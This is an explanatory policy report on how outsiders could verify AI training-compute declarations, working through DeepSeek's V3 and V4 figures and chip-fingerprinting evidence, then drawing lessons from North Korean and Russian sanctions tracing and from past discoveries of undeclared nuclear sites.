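Satellite images can show that a data centre exists, but not what its chips are computing, so outsiders usually have to start from the developer's own account of a training run. In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published an unusually detailed account of training its V3 model. It gives the model's size, the amount of training text, the type and number of chips, and the hours they ran. A declaration under an international agreement would need roughly the same figures. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with one another, which rules out careless fabrication, but a developer that falsified its figures carefully could make them consistent too.

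Outsiders would probably not have noticed this run in satellite images. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which need about 3 megawatts at 1.5 kilowatts each. The largest site that Joshua Clymer's satellite classifier missed was about that size.

### Working out the compute in two ways

A language model consists mainly of adjustable numbers called parameters. It learns from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much, another 4 FLOP. The usual estimate is therefore

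training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any work, so the estimate is

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

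Anyone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get a figure 18 times too high.

The chips provide another estimate. DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s for pre-training, the main stage of the run. The H800 was a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but slower links to other chips. At full speed, the H800s would have performed

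(2.664 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Dividing 3.3 by 9.5 gives 35 per cent of peak, a little below the 40 per cent assumed for the Larkmoor chips. That figure is plausible because chips in a large run spend a lot of time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek found that communication would have taken about as long as computation if it had not overlapped the two.

Lower-precision arithmetic complicates the comparison. DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplications, which make up the bulk of the work, with 8-bit numbers. In theory an H800 processes these twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, which raises the peak to about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and lowers the share used to 17 per cent. The fairest comparison lies between the 8-bit and 16-bit figures, since DeepSeek kept some operations at higher precision. A declaration should state the number format, because a more efficient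 run could otherwise mislead an inspector. If an honest developer reached 60 per cent of the 8-bit peak, for example, it would appear to have used 120 per cent of the 16-bit peak, which is impossible.

### What the check would catch

If DeepSeek had declared 266,000 chip-hours instead of 2.66 million, its chips would have had to run at 3.5 times their 16-bit peak, or 1.7 times their 8-bit peak, so anyone could have rejected the claim. But if DeepSeek had halved both the hours and the tokens, the result would still have been 35 per cent of the 16-bit peak. The calculation only tests whether the figures, all supplied by DeepSeek, agree with each other.

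| Figure | DeepSeek's account | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | Count them in the released model |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | No direct check |
| Chip-hours | 2.664 million | Compare with parameters and tokens, or time the same design on similar chips |
| Chip type | H800 | Traces in the released model match Nvidia's Hopper generation, which also includes the H100 and H200 |
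| Earlier experiments | Left out of the total | None |

Running the design and timing it would be a better test than the arithmetic. DeepSeek's figures imply that each chip processed about 1,540 tokens a second. The company published the design in detail, so an independent laboratory with a similar cluster could run it for an hour and measure the speed. This would check the number of chip-hours needed per token, but not the number of tokens.

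DeepSeek would have had to misreport its figures by a fairly large margin to hide a 10^25 FLOP run. Training V3 with that much compute would have required about 45 trillion tokens, three times the stated number, and would have taken the same cluster about five and a half months instead of less than two.

### The compute outside the published total

DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours, which include the later training stages, by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that the result, $5.576 million, excluded earlier research and experiments, but the figure became famous as the cost of developing V3.

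Some of those experiments used a lot of compute. To test its 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each. The larger was similar to its earlier model V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, so training it once took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 4 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek also had to train a 16-bit version for comparison. It may have run many other trials that it did not describe, since the same 2,048 chips could complete more than six runs the size of V3's in a year.

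Outside analysts can estimate how much compute goes to such work only if the company publishes its financial accounts. Epoch AI, for example, compared the research computing costs of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with the estimated cost of the final training runs for models released about three months later.

Training on other models' outputs raises another accounting problem. V3 learned some of its reasoning from the outputs of R1, another family of DeepSeek models. The published figures include 5,000 chip-hours for this late stage of V3's training but don't list the compute used to train R1. An agreement would need a rule for such cases, because adding all of R1's compute to V3's total would count it twice if R1 had its own declaration, while leaving it out would understate the compute used to produce V3.

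### Disputes over DeepSeek's chips in 2025

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, but gave no evidence. SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they were a mixture that included H800s and H20s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for a time. Even if one of these estimates was right, it would not contradict the V3 report, because the estimates cover the whole company and the report describes a single run on 2,048 chips, about 4 per cent of 50,000.

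The dispute over whether DeepSeek had obtained chips illegally was more serious. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China concluded that DeepSeek had trained on restricted Nvidia chips and extracted capabilities from American models. In June a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s and had tried to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In September DeepSeek acknowledged, in material accompanying a *Nature* paper on R1, that it also owned A100s and had used them in preparatory work.

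The arithmetic cannot be used to tell whether V3 was trained on H800s, because an H100 has the same peak speed. DeepSeek's engineering is weak evidence that it was. The company devoted 20 of each chip's processor cores to moving data between chips, which would make more sense for H800s than for H100s, whose links within a server are faster. Even if DeepSeek used H800s for this run, it could also own H100s.

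### Which chips trained V4?

The allegations about DeepSeek's next major model, V4, began before its release. The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was building its new model with thousands of chips that had been dismantled abroad after inspections. According to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026), Nvidia said that this "seems far-fetched" and that it had seen no evidence of it, while DeepSeek did not respond.

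In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew, according to Arab News, and DeepSeek again did not respond. The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of the American chips and claim to have used Huawei's (Virginia Business).

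When V4 came out in April, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend processors for training. Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 avoided Nvidia's supply chain entirely. Quartz (2026) more cautiously reported that Huawei had acknowledged a role but that nobody outside the companies knew how the work was divided. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), is less helpful than the V3 report because its section on the training setup gives token counts and learning rates but not the chips or hours used.

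The first detailed technical evidence came on November 12, nearly seven months after the release. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* describes a search for traces of the hardware in the models. Before training, software fills a model with random numbers. Their pattern depends on a starting value, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its cores. Training changes the numbers, but some of the pattern survives.

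Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and layouts for ones that reproduced these traces. V3 matched Hopper chips, as DeepSeek had stated. V4-Flash, the smaller version of V4, matched Blackwell chips with 148 cores, and the larger V4-Pro matched Blackwell chips with 152. The group expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation. For the six Chinese models it linked to Blackwells, the strongest matches were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

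This evidence is unusually easy to share, because anyone can download the released models and repeat the search. But it identifies the chip that created the starting numbers, not necessarily the one that did the training. DeepSeek could have begun on Blackwells and done later work on Ascends. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, covers further training of the V4 models on Ascend chips. The method also cannot show where the Blackwells were or how DeepSeek got access to them, so a Chinese official could reply that they were in a rented data centre abroad.

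The method may also not work for long. A developer could create the model's starting numbers on a permitted chip and then move the model to restricted ones. Now that the method is public, developers who want to hide their use of restricted chips have a good reason to do this.

### Estimating a run that nobody has described

Developers often withhold the figures needed for these checks. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, found no public information about the chips used to train more than 40 per cent of the models it analysed. Without these figures, outsiders have to use less direct clues.

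The speed at which a service generates text is some evidence of the model's size. To generate a token, a chip must read every active parameter from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so a model with 37 billion active parameters, stored as one byte each, can produce at most about 90 tokens a second for a single user on one chip. A provider can exceed this limit by splitting the model across several chips, and outsiders rarely know how many.

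Price is a less reliable guide, because a company may sell at a loss or find cheaper ways to run its model. With inputs of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs only 27 per cent as many FLOP per token as its predecessor, V3.2, even though it has more active parameters. An outsider who inferred size from running costs could easily have concluded that V4-Pro was the smaller model. Outsiders can also learn almost nothing from speed and price about the number of training tokens, which the calculation requires as well.

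Staff accounts and job advertisements can help identify the hardware. According to a report by the Chinese news outlet 36Kr, translated in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, DeepSeek had a serious training failure in mid-2025, and moving its software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips contributed to the model's delay. Epoch AI (2026) examined 1,604 Chinese AI job postings, and its best guess was that Chinese developers often run models on domestic chips but rarely pre-train large models on them. This makes it less likely that V4 was developed entirely on Huawei chips, but it is not evidence about DeepSeek in particular.

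The resulting estimates have wide error ranges. Epoch AI's model database labels its compute estimates "confident", "likely" or "speculative", which correspond to errors of up to about a factor of 3, 10 or 30. Even a factor of three in either direction would put V3's training compute anywhere from 1.1 × 10^24 to almost 10^25 FLOP, though the actual error should be much smaller if DeepSeek reported its figures honestly.

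Estimates of the number of chips are similarly uncertain. Unemployment Labs thinks V4-Pro needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips, but gives a full range of 750 to 6,000. It tested its method on V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the disclosed 2,048. But it assumed that the chips ran at 35 per cent of peak, which is what DeepSeek's own V3 figures imply, so the match is weaker evidence that the method works than it would otherwise be.

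### Why test scores are becoming a poorer guide

Investigators can also estimate a model's training compute by comparing its benchmark results with those of models whose compute is known. This works only while the compute needed to reach a given score stays fairly stable. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests, the V4-Flash base model beat the base model of V3.2, an updated V3, on most benchmarks. An outsider who relied on scores would have wrongly inferred that V4-Flash took more compute.

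DeepSeek attributes the gain to better design, data and training methods. If such improvements cut the compute needed for a given score by two-thirds each year, a score that took 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would take about 10^24 by early 2027. An investigator still using the 2024 relationship between compute and scores would accuse an honest developer of a run ten times its true size.

Distillation, which means training on another model's outputs, further weakens the link between compute and benchmark scores. If one company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a model and another trains a smaller model on that model's answers, the smaller one may score much higher than expected for its own compute. The official who accused DeepSeek of using Blackwells also said that V4 had probably relied on distillation from leading American models, according to Deccan Herald. V4's last training stage also combined several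 specialist models that DeepSeek had trained separately. Strong benchmark results can still be a reason to ask a developer for its records, but they are poor evidence that it exceeded a limit.

### Existing duties to report large runs

The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty that resembles a declaration. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. California and New York use a threshold ten times higher, mainly to decide which developers must publish safety information and report incidents.

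| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Must the developer report the run itself? | Yes, to the European Commission, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will | No | No |
| Other main duties | Risk assessment, security and serious-incident reports | Published safety information, incident reports within 15 days | Published safety information, incident reports within 72 hours |
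| Start | August 2025, with Commission fines possible from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also required developers nationwide to tell the US government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The higher threshold covered very few models at first. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first in Epoch AI's data with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These counts include only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate, so a secret run would not appear.

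There appears to be no public case of an outsider catching a false or missing report of a training run. The American state laws give outsiders little to check, because developers do not have to report the number of FLOP. The EU's law gives them more, because it requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Researchers could compare that list with their own estimates and ask about any large model that was missing. But a missing model would not prove a breach, because a developer can argue that its model poses no such risk despite exceeding the threshold.

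Compliance is hard to verify when a model is close to a compute threshold, as V4-Pro is. DeepSeek trained its 49 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, which took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 per cent below the EU threshold. The EU also counts training after pre-training, which could easily have used the remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP. But the Commission's guidelines allow developers an error of up to 30 per cent in their own estimates, ten times the gap, so nobody could show from the published figures that DeepSeek had to report the model.

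## Sanctions on North Korea and Russia: tracing ships, shell companies and electronics

Public cases of chip smuggling go back only a few years, too short a time to show how smugglers respond to repeated exposure. Sanctions cases go back further. Investigators of North Korean and Russian trade have named ships, owners and the makers of individual microchips, often using data that anyone could buy. Publishing their findings rarely stopped the trade on its own. The trade fell most sharply when governments also pressured the banks, traders and countries involved.

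### How the UN Panel followed oil tankers

The UN Security Council set up its Panel of Experts on North Korea in 2009, after the country's second nuclear test. The Panel published 20 reports between 2010 and 2024, according to a document from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its eight experts included nationals of Russia and China. Unlike nuclear inspectors, they had no agreed right to enter a site, and they could not force a bank or shipping company to hand over records.

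Much of the Panel's work concerned oil. UN sanctions limit North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year. Tankers evade the limit by passing oil to North Korean ships at sea or by delivering it directly to the North Korean port of Nampo.

Ship-tracking signals often provide the first lead. Large ships carry an Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter that broadcasts the ship's identity and position to help prevent collisions. Companies collect these signals and sell the records. A crew can switch the transmitter off or broadcast a false identity, so investigators look for gaps in the signal and impossible movements. A gap proves little by itself, since receivers also lose signals in crowded waters.

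Satellite images can show where a ship is after it stops broadcasting its position. The Panel named Sansha Bay as the most prominent place in Chinese waters for intermediary oil transfers. Windward, which sells ship-tracking analysis, detected ships there whose signals had disappeared, and satellite images showed ships anchored where it expected them.

Company records and government notices add names and dates. The Panel reported that the tanker Koti had manipulated tracking records for several days in late 2017, but did not say exactly when the tanker met a North Korean ship. *Understanding DPRK Ship-to-Ship Transfers Using Public Records*, a blog post by the company-data vendor Sayari, took the date, December 9, from an American sanctions listing. It also identified the Taiwanese company that had leased out the tanker shortly before the meeting.

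Governments supplied evidence that the Panel could not have collected alone. GTR's *North Korea scaling up vessel acquisition to dodge fuel import cap* describes a submission from 52 countries that identified 45 tanker deliveries between January and August 2022. The Panel's report suggested that nearly 800,000 barrels reached Nampo in that time, or about 17,800 per delivery. Nobody outside North Korea could measure how full the tankers were. But the 45 deliveries would have stayed under the annual cap only if they averaged less than 11,100 barrels, so the finding of a breach was more certain than the estimate of its size.

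### From the Courageous to its owner

The tanker Courageous is one of the best-documented cases, because it ended in an American court.

1. **Identify the ship.** It had used the name Sea Prima during much of the illegal trade. Its International Maritime Organization number, 8617524, stayed the same, as these numbers do when a ship changes its name, flag or owner.
2. **Find the gap.** S&P Global's *Oil Tanker Seized by U.S. Authorities for Illegal North Korean Trade* (2021) reports that the ship stopped transmitting its position between August and December 2019. Earlier signals had placed it at Kaohsiung in Taiwan.
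3. **Find the other ship.** During the gap, it passed oil worth $1.5 million to the North Korean tanker Saebyol, which unloaded at Nampo. According to the US Justice Department, satellite images had captured the transfer.
4. **Look up the owner.** The registered owner at the time was New Eastern Shipping, according to Splash247.
5. **Find the person in charge.** The US Treasury said that Kwek Kee Seng, a Singaporean, had closely coordinated the transfers and supervised a delivery to North Korea.

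The quantity is plausible. At about $75 a barrel, roughly the price of diesel in Asia at the time, $1.5 million would buy 20,000 barrels. That would fill about two-thirds of a tanker with the 3,912-tonne capacity that Lloyd's List gives.

An outsider could have completed the first four steps with purchased data, but the fifth depended on state power. The same was true of Megaspeed, whose registered shareholder may or may not be its real owner. American prosecutors alleged that front companies had routed payments through the US financial system, and those alleged payments also gave American courts their legal basis for seizing the ship.

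Cambodia seized the Courageous in March 2020, and a New York court gave the United States ownership in July 2021, according to NK News' *US seizes Singaporean oil tanker for violating North Korea sanctions*. Hart Energy reported at the time that Kwek faced charges of conspiring to evade sanctions and launder money but was still at large. The seizure came within months of the transfers, but the public learned of the case only in April 2021, about 16 months after the gap in the signals ended.

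### Standard of proof and right of reply

The Panel followed guidance that a Security Council working group wrote in 2006, which did not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Broadly, experts should rely on verified documents, direct observation or several independent sources, and should let those they accuse respond where possible. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1732 (2006)* only took note of these methods "with interest" and asked the Council's committees to do the same, so they were never a strict legal standard.

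The *Compendium* of a later review of UN sanctions records that some members of expert groups favoured clear, public rules on evidence. They thought such rules would make governments feel more secure in dealing with the groups and more willing to share information.

The Winson Group case shows how private and official investigators can examine the same suspected sanctions evasion. In March 2021 C4ADS and the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, alleged that the Singapore oil trader was a "key node" in North Korea's oil imports. They reported that ships linked to Winson had met the tanker Diamond 8 several times and probably supplied it with oil. Winson strongly denied the claims. GTR's *UN probes links between Singapore oil trader and North Korea sanctions evasion* reports that the UN Panel later alleged new links.

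Like the Panel, RUSI and C4ADS could publish a denial, but the Panel could also question governments in the Council's name and report which ones had failed to answer. It received confidential evidence and reported on a fixed timetable to the states that had imposed the sanctions. Its experts included Russian and Chinese nationals, which made its findings harder to dismiss as American propaganda.

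For its March 2021 report, the UN Panel of Experts (2021) estimated illegal oil deliveries from the confidential imagery, data and calculations of one unnamed state. Readers could not repeat that work, and being able to do so is the main advantage of open sources.

### The Russian veto and the eleven-state team

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the Panel's mandate, which expired on April 30. *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an assessment on the North Korea website 38 North, argues that Russia wanted to silence the Panel, which had just published a 615-page final report on North Korea's sanctions evasion and international partners. The sanctions still bind every UN member.

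Eleven countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team in October 2024 to continue the work, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). They are the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan and South Korea.

The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets and more than 11,000 troops, according to Euromaidan Press' summary of the report, *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The second, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Korean IT workers abroad. Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions* reports that the team found North Korea stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency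 between January and September. In January 2026 the US government raised the total for 2025 to more than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026).

The new team draws on much the same mixture of sources. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT’s DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) lists submissions from member states, private-sector intelligence and open sources. Russia cannot veto the team's reports. But neither Russia nor China takes part, and North Korea calls the team illegal and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. The evidence may be as good as before, but the team has less authority with the governments that most need persuading. An AI agreement could avoid this trade-off between independence and authority by giving its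 experts a mandate that no single party can end.

### Reading the chips in Russian weapons

The weapons Russia fires at Ukraine are an unusual source of physical evidence. *Silicon Lifeline*, a 2022 RUSI study by Byrne, Somerville and Byrne, reported on 27 Russian weapons and other military systems, from cruise missiles to communications equipment. Inspectors found at least 450 different foreign-made components. American companies appeared to have made 317 of them, or 70 per cent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine* (2022).

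The method resembles the teardown of Huawei's processor but usually requires less laboratory work. Inspectors open the weapon, photograph the circuit boards and read the markings on each component. A logo and part number identify the maker and model. A date code shows when the component was made, and a lot code may let the maker look up which distributor bought it. The distributor may have sold it to a reseller, though, and the maker often can't trace it past the distributor.

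A component's date matters most when checking for sanctions violations. BBC's *Tighter export controls on electronics could hamper Russia's war effort* shows a Texas Instruments chip from a Russian missile, but the chip is dated 1988, so it is not evidence of evasion in 2022. RUSI's *Russian weapons in Ukraine powered by hundreds of Western parts* (2022) notes that many other components were of the kind found in microwaves and were not subject to export controls. The study is strong evidence that Russian weapons depended on Western electronics, but much weaker evidence that anyone broke the law.

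To find later sales, investigators search customs records for the same brands and part numbers. *Decision to leave* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale, using Russian import records that included trademarks as well as traders and prices. A trademark can reveal a Western product even if the seller is in Hong Kong. Investigators then look up the seller. A company that registered after February 2022 and ships controlled electronics only to Russia is an obvious one to investigate.

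Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024) found that controlled goods reached Russia largely through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* reports that Russian buyers keep setting up shell companies in Kazakhstan to buy electronics and drones.

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the transaction records that outsiders could obtain unofficially have been incomplete since 2023. In an article reposted on benborges.xyz (2025), the Russian investigative outlet The Insider found that some microchip importers had disappeared from the customs data although tax records showed them trading much as before. An investigator who relied on customs data alone would have concluded that these companies had stopped importing.

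### Goods that never reached Armenia

Mirror statistics depend less on Russian records. They compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports of the same goods. *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) compares exports recorded by the European Union and Britain with imports recorded by countries including Armenia and Kyrgyzstan.

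Take one category of vehicle parts. Between 2017 and 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded imports worth 89 to 110 per cent of the exports that the EU and Britain recorded. In 2022 the ratio fell to 30 per cent. For every $100 million of parts that left Europe on paper, the missing amount was therefore

$100 million − $30 million = $70 million.

For a category of engine parts, the ratio fell from 95 to 17 per cent.

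The two records seldom match exactly, even in honest trade. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. A change in the gap from earlier years is therefore better evidence than the gap itself. Chupilkin and colleagues found no similar change in Europe's trade with India, so a general fault in European records is unlikely to explain it.

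Armenia and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia, and lorries from Europe can cross Russia to reach them, so the obvious explanation is that many goods never left Russia. Across Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Kazakhstan, the gap was more than $2 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. The figures cannot identify the traders or prove what happened to any particular shipment.

In the server trade between Malaysia and China, by contrast, recorded imports exceed recorded exports, so a treaty body would need to look for gaps in both directions.

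### How much still reaches Russia?

The most recent estimates come from the KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics. Its *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) covers 50 types of goods that Western governments consider critical to the war, including microchips and navigation equipment. It found that the value of Russia's imports of these goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period, and that China supplied about 75 per cent of what remained.

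An earlier KSE study of Russian transaction records was much less encouraging, finding that imports of battlefield goods in 2023 were only 10 per cent below their pre-sanctions level, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*.

The estimates may differ partly because they cover different periods and lists of goods. But the newer estimate also relies on other countries' reported exports to Russia, which those countries have a reason to hide. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that this method systematically undercounts evasion and that China and Hong Kong are likely sources of the error. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 per cent of these goods in 2023, does not report product-level figures. Reduced reporting may therefore explain some of the apparent fall.

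*EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) estimates that the embargoes cut direct EU exports of the highest-priority goods to Russia by 93 per cent. It found only limited evidence that EU goods reached Russia through countries friendly to Moscow. Substitutes from China, India and Turkey mattered more, so an investigator who follows only Western brands would miss much of Russia's replacement supply.

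### What exposure changed

More than a decade of published reports had identified North Korea's suppliers without making the trade much harder. In 2022 the UN Panel of Experts reported that in general the same entities, networks and vessels "continued unhindered", using the same methods in the same places. The United States seized two ships, the Courageous and the Wise Honest, but North Korea was buying tankers faster than before.

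Russia's suppliers changed routes more often, probably because they had more to lose from Western sanctions. Chupilkin and colleagues found that new routes through the Caucasus and Central Asia took two to four months to set up. In February 2023, the EU banned the transit through Russia of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Missing trade in those goods then declined relative to missing trade in other goods but did not stop.

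India is the best example of a sudden response. Its monthly exports to Russia of one group of controlled electronics rose from at most about $10 million in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024. The US deputy treasury secretary had reportedly written to Indian banks in July to warn them about such business, and by September exports had fallen to $7 million. Anyone could see the surge in trade statistics, but a threat to the banks' access to the American financial system probably did more to end it.

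Two other findings support this view of banks. Rerouting was smaller for goods usually bought with a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay that requires banks to check both sides of the deal. *The Effectiveness of EU Export Bans on Military Goods* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the EU's bans at first raised trade costs by only 19 per cent. Stronger enforcement and pressure on intermediary countries in early 2024 then cut exports to 8 per cent of their pre-war level.

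Russia also pays more, but estimates of how much more vary widely. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid for goods in the same categories, a premium of about 300 per cent. Across all suppliers, the premium over world prices was below 50 per cent for most of the war, and it seems to have declined recently. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, and some of the difference may reflect better products within a category. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that the results depend heavily on how they handled outliers and combined unlike goods.

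The Latvian intelligence agency SAB (2026) puts the extra cost of sanctioned Western goods at about $130 billion since the invasion, or $32.5 billion a year. The Insider's figure for all the sanctioned products that Russia imported in 2024 is $22 billion. The extra cost of goods can't exceed their total cost, so the two figures must cover different goods or at least one of them is wrong.

Even a moderate price premium reduces how much Russia can buy on a fixed budget. If its spending on these goods halved while prices rose by 50 per cent, the quantity would fall by two-thirds. The evidence therefore supports the view that sanctions raised Russia's costs and caused some lasting fall in supply, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for either.

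### Where AI chips differ

AI chip smugglers use many of the same techniques, because the chips are also small, valuable and easy to resell through new companies. The two trades are quite different in other ways.

| | Electronics for Russian weapons | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many companies in several countries | Nvidia and a few others, with most production at TSMC |
| Price of one unit | Often a few dollars | Tens of thousands of dollars |
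| Where they end up | Spread across thousands of weapons | Mostly in large buildings with a lot of power |
| Useful life | Ends when the weapon explodes | Several years |
| Must they enter the country? | Yes | No, because users can rent them abroad |

The first three differences favour the investigator. Texas Instruments could not follow every cheap component through its distributors, but Nvidia could reasonably record the serial number and location of a $40,000 processor. Satellite images can also reveal a large cluster. However, investigators cannot recover AI chips from the remains of weapons, as they did with the electronics in Russian missiles.

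Higher prices would do less to stop a training run than to stop a long war. The 3,000 chips needed for a 10^25 FLOP run in 100 days would cost about $113 million at the $300,000 per eight-chip server assumed for Larkmoor. A 50 per cent premium would add $56 million and the 300 per cent premium that Russia pays China would add $338 million, either of which many governments could afford.

Displacement is also more damaging when the goods last. Russia needs new components to replace every missile it fires, so closing a route for three months reduces how many it can build. But if smugglers move 3,000 AI chips before investigators expose their route, those chips can be used for repeated runs for years. Stopping the next shipment would not affect them, so an inspector would have to find the chips themselves.

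A Russian missile factory must physically obtain the microchips it uses, but AI developers can rent computing power abroad. Chinese developers could therefore train larger models than before even if chip imports into China fell to zero, and neither customs records nor mirror statistics would show this.

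## Undeclared nuclear sites: what open sources found, missed and got wrong

Nuclear inspectors have spent decades checking what states declare and looking for what they leave out. Private researchers joined this work around 2000, when companies began selling satellite images sharp enough to show individual buildings. In five well-known cases between 2002 and 2021, these researchers found one group of sites largely by themselves, identified sites in three cases only after exiles or governments had pointed to them, and were badly wrong in the fifth.

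The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Its standard agreements require governments to declare all their stocks of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). The hardest part of making a bomb is usually getting the material, which is either plutonium from a reactor or uranium enriched to contain far more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does.

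### Natanz and the exile group

On August 14, 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. In prepared remarks, *Remarks by Alireza Jafarzadeh on New Information on Top Secret Projects* (Jafarzadeh, 2002), the group's spokesman named the nearest village to Natanz, two construction firms and a front company, Kala-Electric, with its street address. He described Arak as a heavy-water project, which suggested plans for a type of reactor well suited to making plutonium. He gave no purpose for Natanz in those remarks, but in a news report the next day, Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), the group called it a fuel production plant.

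The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, used the exiles' directions to find the site in a commercial image archive. Drawing on confidential sources as well as the image, it judged in December that the buildings were unlikely to be a fuel plant and were most likely meant for gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. IAEA officials reached Natanz on February 21, 2003. They saw about 160 centrifuges, running without uranium, and parts for 1,000 more, according to *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003).

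American intelligence almost certainly knew first. In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (Arms Control Wonk, 2006), the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis cites a trade newsletter's report that US analysts had spent about a year building a case from reconnaissance images and procurement data. They gave the IAEA the coordinates of both sites around mid-2002. Gerami and Goldschmidt (2012), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002–2006*, put that briefing nearly three months before the press conference. They add that several governments had been warning the agency since the early 1990s, but that inspectors needed Iran's cooperation to enter a suspected site.

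Lewis also argues that someone leaked the American findings to the exiles. The exiles credited their own network inside Iran, while the Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran* reports a widespread belief that the evidence came from Israeli intelligence. A leak would fit the timing, and a group repeating second-hand information could easily have got the plant's purpose wrong. But an informant who had seen only a building site could have made the same mistake. Some of the group's details, such as a row between the atomic energy organisation and the local governor's office, sound more like local gossip than satellite intelligence. No public evidence settles the question. If there was a leak, the exiles' statement and the American briefing came from the same source, and an analyst who counted them as two would be overconfident.

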